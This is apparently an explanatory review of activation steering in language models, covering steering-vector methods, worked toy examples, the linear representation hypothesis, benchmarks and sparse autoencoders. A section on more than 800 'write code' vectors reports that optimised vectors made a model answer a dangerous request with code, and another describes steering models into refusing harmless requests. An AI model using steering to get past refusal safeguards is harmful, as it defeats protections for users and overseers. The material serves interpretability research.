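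Finally, an experimenter can freeze the model's weights and train v by gradient descent, so that adding it makes a set of example replies more likely. A variant also makes contrasting replies less likely. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compares both kinds of trained vector with the difference of means.

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023, using a single pair of prompts. That year, Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention heads to get more truthful answers, and Zou and colleagues gave the field one of its names, representation engineering. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues applied the difference of means to Llama 2, calling the method contrastive activation addition.

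Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied when this last method works, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the two activations in each pair pointed in similar directions across pairs, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the resulting vector. Braun also found that seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

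### A worked example

In a toy example, the residual stream h has only two entries. It averages (2, 1) on prompts that lead to cheerful replies and (0, 1) on prompts that lead to neutral ones, so the difference of means is v = (2, 0). The model has only two words, one cheerful and one neutral, and its later weights take the dot product of h with u = (0.5, −1). The result, u·h, is the cheerful word's logit minus the neutral word's, which is also the log-odds of the cheerful word.

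On a new prompt the stream is (0, 1). The log-odds are 0.5 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so the probability of the cheerful word is 1 / (1 + e¹), or 27%. Adding multiples of v gives:

| Strength s | Stream | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−2, 1) | −2 | 12% |
| 0 | (0, 1) | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | (6, 1) | 2 | 88% |

Each step adds v·u = 1 to the log-odds, which raises the probability by 23 percentage points near the middle and by less towards either end.

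The example also shows why the subtraction matters. If we add the cheerful average (2, 1) itself, the stream becomes (2, 2), and the log-odds are still −1. The average is longer than v, but it is at right angles to u. Its second entry, which cheerful and neutral prompts have in common, cancels the effect of the first.

### The first-order estimate

In a real model there is no single vector u between a middle layer and the output, but calculus supplies a local substitute. Let m(h) be the difference between two logits, as a function of the stream at the steered layer. Its gradient ∇m lists how fast m changes with each entry of h. For small strengths,

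> m(h + s v) ≈ m(h) + s (v·∇m)

In the toy example, the gradient is u everywhere, so the estimate is exact. In a transformer, the gradient combines all the routes from the steered layer to the output. Adding v affects the output directly through the unembedding and indirectly through later attention heads and MLP neurons.

For a difference-of-means vector v, v·∇m can be small, because v reflects how activations differ between two groups of prompts, while the gradient reflects what later layers respond to. There is reason to expect some overlap, since writing information that no later layer reads does little to reduce the training loss. But the gradient depends on the prompt, so the same vector can have different effects on different inputs. Braun notes that vectors that work on average often have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular inputs.

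The estimate is also reliable only for small changes. A neuron whose gate input is −6 is nearly switched off, and because SiLU is almost flat there, the gradient through that neuron is close to zero. A steering vector that raises the gate input by 8 takes it to 2, where SiLU is 1.76. This switches the neuron on, an effect the estimate misses. By contrast, when a softmax already gives nearly all its weight to one option, pushing further in that direction changes almost nothing.

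Normalisation causes a more general failure. The next table repeats the worked example with the stream divided by its root mean square before u is applied.

| Strength s | Without normalisation | With normalisation | First-order estimate, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 58% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% | 100% |

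With normalisation, the probability does not exceed 67% at any strength s. As s grows, the original stream becomes a negligible part of the total, so the later weights receive little more than a rescaled copy of v.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a full transformer. If an experimenter adds v at every position and keeps increasing the strength, the logits approach those of the normalised vector alone, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. In their experiments on eleven models, a vector for joy at a strength of 200 put words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens.

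They also analysed moderate strengths, using a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. The total probability of words related to the concept follows an S-curve as strength increases. But most individual words become more likely, then less likely as probability concentrates on a few words. Unrelated words peak before related ones, which leaves a range of strengths where the concept is prominent but the text still varies.

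Steering also makes a language model worse at predicting ordinary text. In the simplified model, the increase in prediction error grows with the square of the steering strength near zero, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase. This happens because training has already minimized the prediction error, and near a minimum a small change in any direction has almost no effect. On a million tokens of web text, the eleven models showed the same pattern at small strengths, and their error levelled off at large ones.

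### Steered and natural activations

A steering vector might work by recreating the activation the model would have if it showed the behaviour without steering. Or it might push the output towards that behaviour from a state the model never normally enters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested these possibilities.

Researchers first tested an edit that does replace one state with another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a series of moves and write the current state after each one. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of this bit but left the written token alone. The model applied the next move to the edited bit in 80% of test cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other. Random edits of the same kind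 succeeded about 2% of the time. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit had not simply inserted an answer.

The next test used function vectors, which come from averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made Llama translate from English to Spanish, and another made Qwen put verbs into the past tense. Each starting prompt contained scrambled examples, such as "dog" paired with the Spanish for "cat", and had a matching prompt with correct examples.

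Steering did not seem to work by recreating the natural activation. Copying that activation from the correct prompt at the same layer achieved less than 2% of the effect of copying activations at that layer and all later ones. The successful steering vectors achieved 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts' activations. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect.

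Shih and colleagues tested only two model-task pairs, chosen because steering worked well on them. Even so, their results show that a steered activation can produce a behaviour without resembling the activation that normally precedes it. When they tested whether the effect depended on the particular vector, Llama responded mainly to the one for its task, but Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length.

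### Steering as a shift in belief

In the worked example, the log-odds moved in a straight line and the probability followed an S-curve. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in real models (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2026). They treat steering as a change in how strongly the model believes that a concept applies, for example that it should answer as a particular persona.

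The account also covers in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis are its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues assume that steering changes the prior, because it adds the same amount whatever the prompt says, and that examples supply evidence. With N examples and steering strength s,

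> log-odds = b + a s + γ Nᵖ

Here b is the model's starting point, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and p describe how evidence accumulates. Since p is usually below 1, each new example counts for a little less than the one before.

Suppose b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and p = 0.5. With no examples and no steering, the model shows the behaviour 2% of the time. Without steering, it reaches 50% at 16 examples, where the square root of N is 4. It needs 9 examples at a steering strength of 1, 4 at a strength of 2, and 25 at a strength of −1.

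To test the formula, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements were things it would say. The prompt included up to 128 earlier answers in the voice of a persona, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. They measured the probability of the persona's answer at 33 steering strengths, fitted the formula's four numbers for each persona, and predicted the probabilities at strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas. The formula also predicted how many earlier answers would bring the probability to 50% at each strength, with a correlation of 0.97.

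Three other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, gave correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. The fit was weakest, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show.

The formula held only for steering strengths up to about 1.5 or 3 in either direction, depending on the persona. At greater strengths, answers drifted towards chance (50%), even when the prompt contained many examples. The formula describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

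An S-curve alone is weak evidence that a model has beliefs in any interesting sense. The toy model produced one from a dot product and a softmax, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived one without mentioning belief. The more informative result is that examples and steering add together, so a single value of a describes the effect of steering at every number of examples.

Jalal-Kamali's results fit a straight line less well. Converted to log-odds, his percentages rise from −3.2 at a strength of −0.5 to −0.4 at zero and 1.8 at a strength of 1. The slope is therefore about 5.5 per unit of strength below zero but only 2.2 above it. The figure at −0.5 rests on two replies out of 50, so the slope below zero is very uncertain.

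### Prompt tokens and prefix steering

The formula compares steering with prompting by their effects on behaviour. Zhu and Zhu compare them inside a single attention head and prove that changing an existing token's activation can have exactly the same effect on the head's output as adding a token to the prompt.

Suppose the head's output is a single number, the average of token values weighted by attention. One token has weight 1 and value 0, and the last token of the prompt has weight 1 and value 2. Adding an instruction token with weight 2 and value 5 would make the output (0 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 3. Steering can produce the same output without the instruction token by raising the last token's weight from 1 to 3 and its value from 2 to 4, which gives (0 + 12) / 4 = 3.

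In general, this requires a way to change how much attention the token receives without changing its value. The proof covers one head at one layer and holds everything else fixed, so it doesn't show that steering can replace a prompt throughout a model. The match is exact for only some of the later tokens that might attend to the steered one. In tests on the open model OLMo 3 7B, errors grew as more tokens had to be matched.

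A prompt influences the whole reply although it appears only at the start, so Zhu and Zhu tried steering only at the start too. Prefix steering adds the vector only at the final token of the prompt and perhaps at the next few tokens. Jalal-Kamali, by contrast, added his vector at every position.

They compared steering one token, five tokens and the whole reply in four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks involved safety, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering the whole reply, with less loss of accuracy on general questions and maths. Ordinary prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain answers. The models may tend to box mathematical answers by default, which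 would make an instruction to answer plainly less effective.

Adding a steering vector at a higher strength can partly make up for adding it to fewer tokens. If an attention head attends equally to ten tokens, adding the vector at strength 0.1 to all ten has about the same effect on that head as adding it at strength 1 to one of them.

The formatting tasks show how long the effect can last, because the model wrote out its reasoning between the steered tokens and the final answer. Later tokens could attend directly to the altered activations, or the steering could change the first few words of the reply, which then influence the rest as any text would. The experiments did not separate these two possibilities.

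### How steering towards refusal works

In an April 2026 study, Cheng and colleagues traced a steering vector's effect through the later parts of a model. They studied refusal (declining a request) in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

Activation patching usually compares two prompts and measures one next token. Here both runs use the same prompt and the behaviour extends over a whole reply, so the researchers fed the same reply, token by token, to the model with and without steering. Wherever the two versions favoured different next tokens, they measured the difference between those tokens' logits. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to that difference, where a connection runs from the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of another. Finally, they averaged the estimates over all such positions and many replies.

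Each estimate multiplies the change in the first component's output by a gradient at the second component's input. To reduce the errors of a first-order estimate, the researchers averaged the gradient over ten steering strengths between zero and full. With enough strengths, such averaging accounts for the whole change even when the response is not linear in steering strength.

Between 8% and 11% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logits. The rest recovered almost none of it. About half of the strongest connections led into MLPs, and most of the others led into the values that attention heads copy or straight to the unembedding. Very few led into the queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend.

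The researchers checked this by steering the models to refuse harmless requests while preventing the vector from affecting one kind of component. Without steering, the models refused almost none of these requests.

| What steering could not affect | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Attention weights | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Attention values | 43% | 1% | 51% |
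| Attention values, direct effect only | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| MLP inputs, direct effect only | 71% | 47% | 38% |

The percentages are the share of harmless requests that each model refused. "Direct effect" means the part of the vector that arrives through the residual stream without first passing through other components. Attention weights made little difference in any model. The direct effect on values mattered more than the direct effect on MLPs in Gemma and Llama, but less in Qwen.

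The arithmetic of attention explains part of this result. The experimenters added the same vector at every position, so every value changed by the same amount. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so its average changes by that amount wherever it attends. The keys also all shift equally, which changes all of a query's attention scores by the same amount and so leaves the softmax output unchanged. Normalisation and the way models encode position make both arguments approximate. Neither argument applies to queries, so their small role is an empirical finding about these models.

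Cheng and colleagues examined what the heads did with the vector by passing it through each head's value and output weights and reading the result with the logit lens. For one Gemma head, this gave words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". The method worked even for a vector that gave only meaningless tokens when they applied the logit lens to it directly.

They also compared three steering vectors at the same layer in Gemma and Llama, one from the difference of means and two from gradient training. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction). But their sets of important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found for one vector recovered most of the effect of the others. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

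The worked example suggests why. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, −1) are at right angles, but each adds 1 to the log-odds because the same u reads both. Every steering vector passes through the same weights after the steered layer, and affects the output only through what those weights read. Vectors that produce the same behaviour can therefore share a pathway and still differ greatly otherwise. This may also be why Braun's seven sets of prompts gave different vectors that worked about equally well.

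Another result from Cheng and colleagues fits this explanation. They used gradients to choose which entries of each Gemma vector to keep, set the other entries (about 85%) to zero, and preserved most of the effect. The remaining entries overlapped between vectors more than chance would predict.

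## Whether a direction corresponds to a concept

Experimenters usually name a steering vector after the behaviour it produces, such as refusal or joy. The name implies that the model itself represents refusal along that direction, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), John Hewitt advised researchers to stop depending on it.

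### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis treats an activation as a weighted sum of concept directions:

> h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the unit-length direction for one concept, and each a is the amount of that concept in the current activation. On any one input, most of these amounts are zero.

Hewitt takes the two parts of the hypothesis from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first, "composition as addition", is that a model represents a combination of concepts by adding their vectors. It would represent informal feedback as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing. The second, "intensity as scaling", is that the length of a concept's vector represents the concept's intensity, or how confident the model is that it applies. If a text probably refers to Monday but could mean another day, the Monday vector should be shorter. Steering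 relies on both parts, because it adds a concept's vector to whatever the stream already contains and assumes that a greater strength gives more of the same concept.

The formula describes how a model writes a concept into the stream, but not how later layers read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis? (2026)* proves that the writing and reading directions can be almost at right angles. For example, a model could write a concept as (1, 0) and read it with (1, 10). The dot product is 1, as required, although the vectors are 84° apart. If both vectors must have lengths close to 1, a dot product of 1 means they point in nearly the same direction.

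A formal version from 2024, by Park and colleagues, adds that if concepts don't logically interfere with each other, their directions are at right angles, given a suitable way of measuring angles. Steering one would then leave the others unchanged. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a model has to fit three independent concepts into two dimensions. If their directions are 120° apart, moving the stream one unit along any of them also moves it half a unit backwards along each of the other two. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but the same problem occurs if the model represents more concepts than there are dimensions.

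The hypothesis has a weak form, that some concepts have directions, and a strong form, that all do. The evidence for the weak form is good. Researchers have found directions for refusal, truthfulness and sentiment that both track the concept and change the output. Jalal-Kamali also found a direction for clarifying questions that worked both when he added it and when he removed it.

No experiment can check every concept, so the case for the strong form rests on tests of many concepts and on the architecture. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting 500 concepts at each of four layers in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and a difference of means was among the best. Neurons and attention heads read the stream through dot products, which makes information along a direction the easiest to use. But networks can also store information in other ways. Hewitt cites small recurrent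 networks that learned an onion-like, nonlinear code for position when trained to repeat sequences. Language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's experiments test the two parts of the hypothesis on common language models. He trained steering vectors by gradient descent to make example replies more likely, with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Such penalties usually keep a steered model's predictions close to its original ones. One of his four tasks was negative sentiment. When asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, the steered model had to write something that another language model would classify as negative.

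In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single direction that steered for only one of four tasks at each of four strengths, with a different task each time. If strength controlled the intensity of a single behaviour, increasing it would have produced more of the first behaviour.

In the second experiment, he trained one vector for each of two tasks. Each vector alone steered the model toward its own task, but their sum steered it toward a third, unrelated task. If adding the vectors combined their effects, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

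One objection to trained vectors is that gradient descent can find vectors the model would never produce itself, so they may not correspond to anything the model represents. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural, since an average of many high-dimensional activations is also an odd object. He adds that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. He accepts that some definition of naturalness may exclude his counterexamples, and invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to propose one. The results of Shih and colleagues support part of this reply, because their function vectors came from averages but worked only when they were much longer than the natural differences between activations.

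There is a more specific form of the objection, which is that a trained vector may be a mixture of several concepts. A toy model shows how a mixture could produce Hewitt's second result even if every concept had its own direction. Suppose tasks A, B and C and an ordinary reply all start with a logit of 0, and each steering vector changes the logits by fixed amounts that add exactly:

| Vector added | A | B | C | Most likely result |
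|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | +6 | −6 | +3 | A (95%) |
| v₂ | −6 | +6 | +3 | B (95%) |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | +6 | C (99%) |

Everything here is linear except the final softmax. Both vectors contain some of C, which stays hidden until A and B cancel. Competition between logits can also reproduce the first result. If steering at strength s gives A a logit of 10s − 5 and B a logit of 20s − 30, A has the higher logit at strength 1 (5 versus −10), and B has the higher logit at strength 4 (50 versus 35).

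Hewitt concludes that the models process these directions in a highly nonlinear way. They may well do so, but the behaviour he reports could also occur if the directions mix several concepts. Defending the hypothesis would require a rule for deciding which vectors represent a single concept, and no such rule is generally accepted.

Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, so he does not reject the weak form. But his experiments refute the common inference that a vector which steers for a behaviour at one strength represents it at every strength and in every combination. Anyone who plans to combine two vectors therefore has to test the combination itself.

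### More than 800 vectors for one behaviour

Two years before Hewitt found several behaviours along one direction, the post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* described hundreds of directions for one behaviour in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 entries. The experimenter started with a vector that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8, then used an optimiser to search for more vectors, one at a time, that would produce the same average activation at layer 16. Each new vector had to be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

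The search produced 1,558 vectors before they began to shrink to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model respond to a dangerous request with code, usually in Python. Later vectors mostly produced refusals or plain answers to the request.

One possible explanation, as with Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors, is that the same later weights respond to all of these vectors. If those weights respond only to the stream's component along u = (1, 0), then adding (1, 1) or (1, −1) has the same effect on their output, because each vector adds 1 along u even though the two are at right angles.

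This explanation also predicts that the vectors must be longer when there are more of them. Each of the two vectors is 1.41 times as long as u. With n vectors at right angles that all add 1 along u, they must be at least √n times as long as u, or 28 times for 800 vectors. The original coding vector had a length of 7, and the later ones were much longer. When the experimenter shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual.

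If the coding vectors worked only because they share the direction u, their average should work at least as well as they do. In the toy example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0), which is u itself. But the average of the first 20 coding vectors produced an ordinary refusal, the average of the first three made the model comply in prose, and only the average of the first two sometimes produced code. A single shared direction therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps each vector acts through its own nonlinear routes, which take effect only at high strength. An average of 20 would then fail because it contains each vector at a twentieth of its strength.

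The post suggests two other explanations. The model may have several directions for a common concept such as code, so that it can use whichever interferes least with the rest of the activation. Or the vectors may be adversarial, meaning that the optimiser found unnatural inputs that happen to trigger the behaviour. The vectors' great lengths suggest that they are adversarial, but they also worked on other prompts. The same search also found far fewer vectors for imitating an alien species than for writing code, which would be surprising if an optimiser could find adversarial vectors for any behaviour. The author thought neither explanation was fully correct.

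### Moving along a curve

The days of the week pose a different problem for steering vectors, which move activations in a straight line. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. If the circle were perfect and had a radius of 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre, where no day is much closer than any other. A path around the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

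Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared these two routes. A manifold is a curve or curved surface, and the paper, from Goodfire, proposes steering along one. The researchers asked Llama questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. If h₀ and h₁ are the averages for the starting and final days, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and c(u) is the activation at position u, the two methods are:

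> straight line: h(t) = (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

> curve: h(t) = c((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* compares steering along a curve with steering along a straight line. Each method replaces the model's activation with h(t) as t goes from 0 to 1. Probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but on the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and partway through, the model sometimes favoured words that were not days.

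Wurgaft and colleagues measured the difference by fitting a second curve through the output probabilities the model gives without steering, then adding up how far the steered outputs were from that curve. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

| Task | Departure from natural outputs, straight line | Departure from natural outputs, curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
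| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the straight line strayed 2.8 times as far as the steering curve. The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path through the natural outputs and using an optimiser to find activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the steering curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the path the optimiser found, compared with 42% for the straight line.

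The two methods start and finish at the same activations, so the curve's advantage lies only in the intermediate steps, and it doesn't help someone who just wants the model to answer "Thursday". Those steps may not correspond to anything the model represents, because the researchers had only seven averages and the curve-fitting method supplied every point between them.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested points between the days using the same construction and model, but steered at layer 2, which left most of the network to process the change. The output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They argue that steering at layer 28 had looked smooth because little processing remains between that layer and the output.

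Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything the model might represent between two days, such as time of day, since late on Monday is close to Tuesday. Clock times shifted the activations around the circle by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by about a minute. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle that separates "late" from "early" changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

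Another candidate was uncertainty between two days. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", as the two days became more equally likely, activations moved towards the centre along the line for one of the days, rather than around the circle. When both days were equally likely, activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when one day was certain. This matches the prediction of intensity as scaling that a less certain Monday has a shorter vector.

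Tests on ordinary text also gave some support to composition as addition. Gupta and colleagues ran tens of thousands of 16-token web excerpts that ended in a weekday, along with versions of each that substituted the other six days. Each excerpt's preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations by the same amount. Subtracting this shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven distinct clusters.

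These results fit a version of the linear representation hypothesis in which the weekdays are seven directions that share a plane, although the weekday circle is often cited as evidence against the hypothesis. The results cover only one concept, which has seven discrete values. Continuous concepts such as colour or age could still lie on a curve where every point is meaningful.

### How reliably steering works

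AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering methods with alternatives. For each concept, a language model wrote training examples. Each method then had to bring the concept into replies to unrelated instructions. A judging model gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent and relevant reply that omits the concept scores 0. The researchers chose each steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the rest.

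Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. The only competitive method that edits activations was Wu and colleagues' own, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. Among the main alternatives, the difference of means came next, ahead of sparse autoencoder directions, even when the researchers used labelled data to pick the best one. The difference of means was much more competitive at detecting concepts than at steering, so a direction that identifies a concept well may still be a poor way to produce it.

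Later work has changed parts of this ranking. Hewitt cites a 2025 follow-up as part of the evidence that trained vectors steer better than differences of means and preserve more of the text's quality. Zhu and Zhu found that steering gave stronger control over safety than prompting. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, found that steering and prompting work better together. They tested models on workplace scenarios that each involved several values, such as integrity and confidentiality, and counted a reply as successful only if it complied with all of them.

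| Model | Neither | Prompt listing the values | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 67.4% | 62.4% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6% | 60.5% | 66.2% | 72.6% |

Phi was the only model in which steering alone beat prompting, and the prompt did not help there. Small differences may be unreliable, because a language model judged the replies and two people who checked a sample often disagreed with each other.

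The vectors in this study also show that a direction may not match the concept it is labeled with. Mittal and colleagues first built a vector for each value by contrasting replies that followed all the relevant values with replies that violated them. The vectors for different values were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94, because they captured compliance in general. The researchers then built new contrasts by omitting one value at a time from the prompt. This reduced the similarities to between 0.09 and 0.45 (ignoring sign) but still did not give independent control over each value. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general problem. A direction computed from a limited set of contrasts may include anything else that differs between the two groups, even if the intended concept does have a direction.

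Average scores also hide large differences between inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) found that the same vector could steer a model well on some inputs and in the wrong direction on others.

Braun found that steering Llama 2 7B Chat was less reliable when the activation differences for individual prompts disagreed in direction. A small example suggests why. Suppose the behaviour corresponds to a change of (2, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0.5) on another. The average is (0.5, 0.25), which points partly against the change that the second prompt needs. Averaging more prompts would give a more accurate mean but would not fix this. Braun concludes that a single added vector is too simple to approximate many behaviours, whose representations are often nonlinear. Experimenters can check how well the differences agree before they steer, and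 poor agreement is a warning that steering may be unreliable.

### Inferring representation from behaviour

When a vector reliably produces a behaviour, the layers after the edit can turn that change into the behaviour, at the strengths and on the kinds of prompt tested. But this does not identify the direction the model normally uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on five traits in two models. The vectors shifted behaviour as intended, but so did versions with an added component at right angles to the original. Neither other extraction methods nor more varied prompts could single out the direction the model normally uses.

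Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors with an independent account of what the model represents. It took vectors for 950 concepts, built with four methods at five layers of a small Gemma 2 model, and broke each one down into sparse autoencoder features. If a concept's vector encodes that concept, the feature with the matching label should be prominent. That feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance.

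The disagreement may be partly due to the autoencoders, whose directions did poorly on AxBench at both detecting and producing the concepts in their own labels. Shukla's test therefore shows that two popular ways of assigning concepts to directions disagree almost completely, but it can't establish that the steering vectors are meaningless.

Activations that arise without steering give better evidence about representation. Gupta and colleagues' web excerpts show where Llama's activations for "Monday" lie in ordinary text. An experimenter could then test whether a change of about that size, along the same line, has the effect expected for the concept. Few steering vectors have passed such a test, and those in Shih and colleagues' study failed.

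## Whether an individual neuron has a meaning

A steering vector can point anywhere in activation space, so researchers have to justify the direction they choose. This problem doesn't arise for MLP neurons, because the architecture determines what they are. But most neurons seemed to have no single meaning, so researchers spent years looking for alternatives.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

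Neurons were the first units that researchers interpreted in deep networks, and early studies of image models found many that matched recognisable concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who took part in this work, recalls the most famous exception, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated concepts polysemantic.

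Most neurons in language models seemed to be polysemantic. Cammarata cites two studies from 2023. In one, Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The other, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, used language models to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

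The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. In the version below, the five directions are 72° apart.

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
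|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Eye | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Boat | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron A is positive for dogs, apples and boats, which are unrelated, so it would seem polysemantic to anyone who studied it alone. But a later neuron can still detect dogs. The dot product with the dog direction is 1 for a dog, 0.31 for an apple or a boat, and −0.81 for a heart or an eye. If the later neuron subtracts 0.31 from this product and replaces negative results with zero, it responds only to dogs.

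This works as long as concepts rarely occur together. A dog and a heart together give (0.19, 0.59), which lies along the apple direction, so later neurons would detect only an apple. If each concept independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more appear in only about 0.1%. If each appears in half of all inputs, two or more appear in 81%, and the code is useless. Superposition is therefore plausible for rare concepts, and most concepts that a language model needs are rare. Anthropic's researchers trained a small network with 30 neurons to store 400 features, which showed that small networks can use such a code.

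If language models do the same, the neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers first have to recover the concepts' directions.

### Sparse autoencoders and their costs

The usual tool for recovering these directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units. It has one hidden layer, and *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives its width as tens of thousands or even millions of units. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread sets out the standard version. For an activation x, each hidden unit i computes

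> fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and the network's reconstruction of x is

> x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all the vectors and the constants b to make x̂ close to x while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero. Without the second requirement, a network this wide could reproduce x without separating anything. Each vector dᵢ is the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature. In the pentagon example, a successful autoencoder would have five hidden units, and the unit for dogs would use e = (1, 0) and a constant of −0.31.

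A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can therefore use it in place of the MLP when they trace how a model arrives at an answer.

These tools never reconstruct their input exactly, and the part they miss goes into an error term that nobody can interpret. A wider autoencoder may split a concept into several narrower features. A general feature may also stop responding where a more specific feature covers the same case, which researchers call absorption. Arora and colleagues point out that splitting and absorption can make the learned features polysemantic too. Researchers who follow a model through training also need to fit new features as its weights change.

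A more basic problem is that training the same kind of transcoder twice gives different features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder. With a million features, only 22,000 did. That is about as many stable features as the layer has neurons, if each of its 10,240 neurons is counted twice, once for positive and once for negative activations.

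Many of the stable features were copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In most of their training runs, more than half of the features that recurred were neuron features. Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers.

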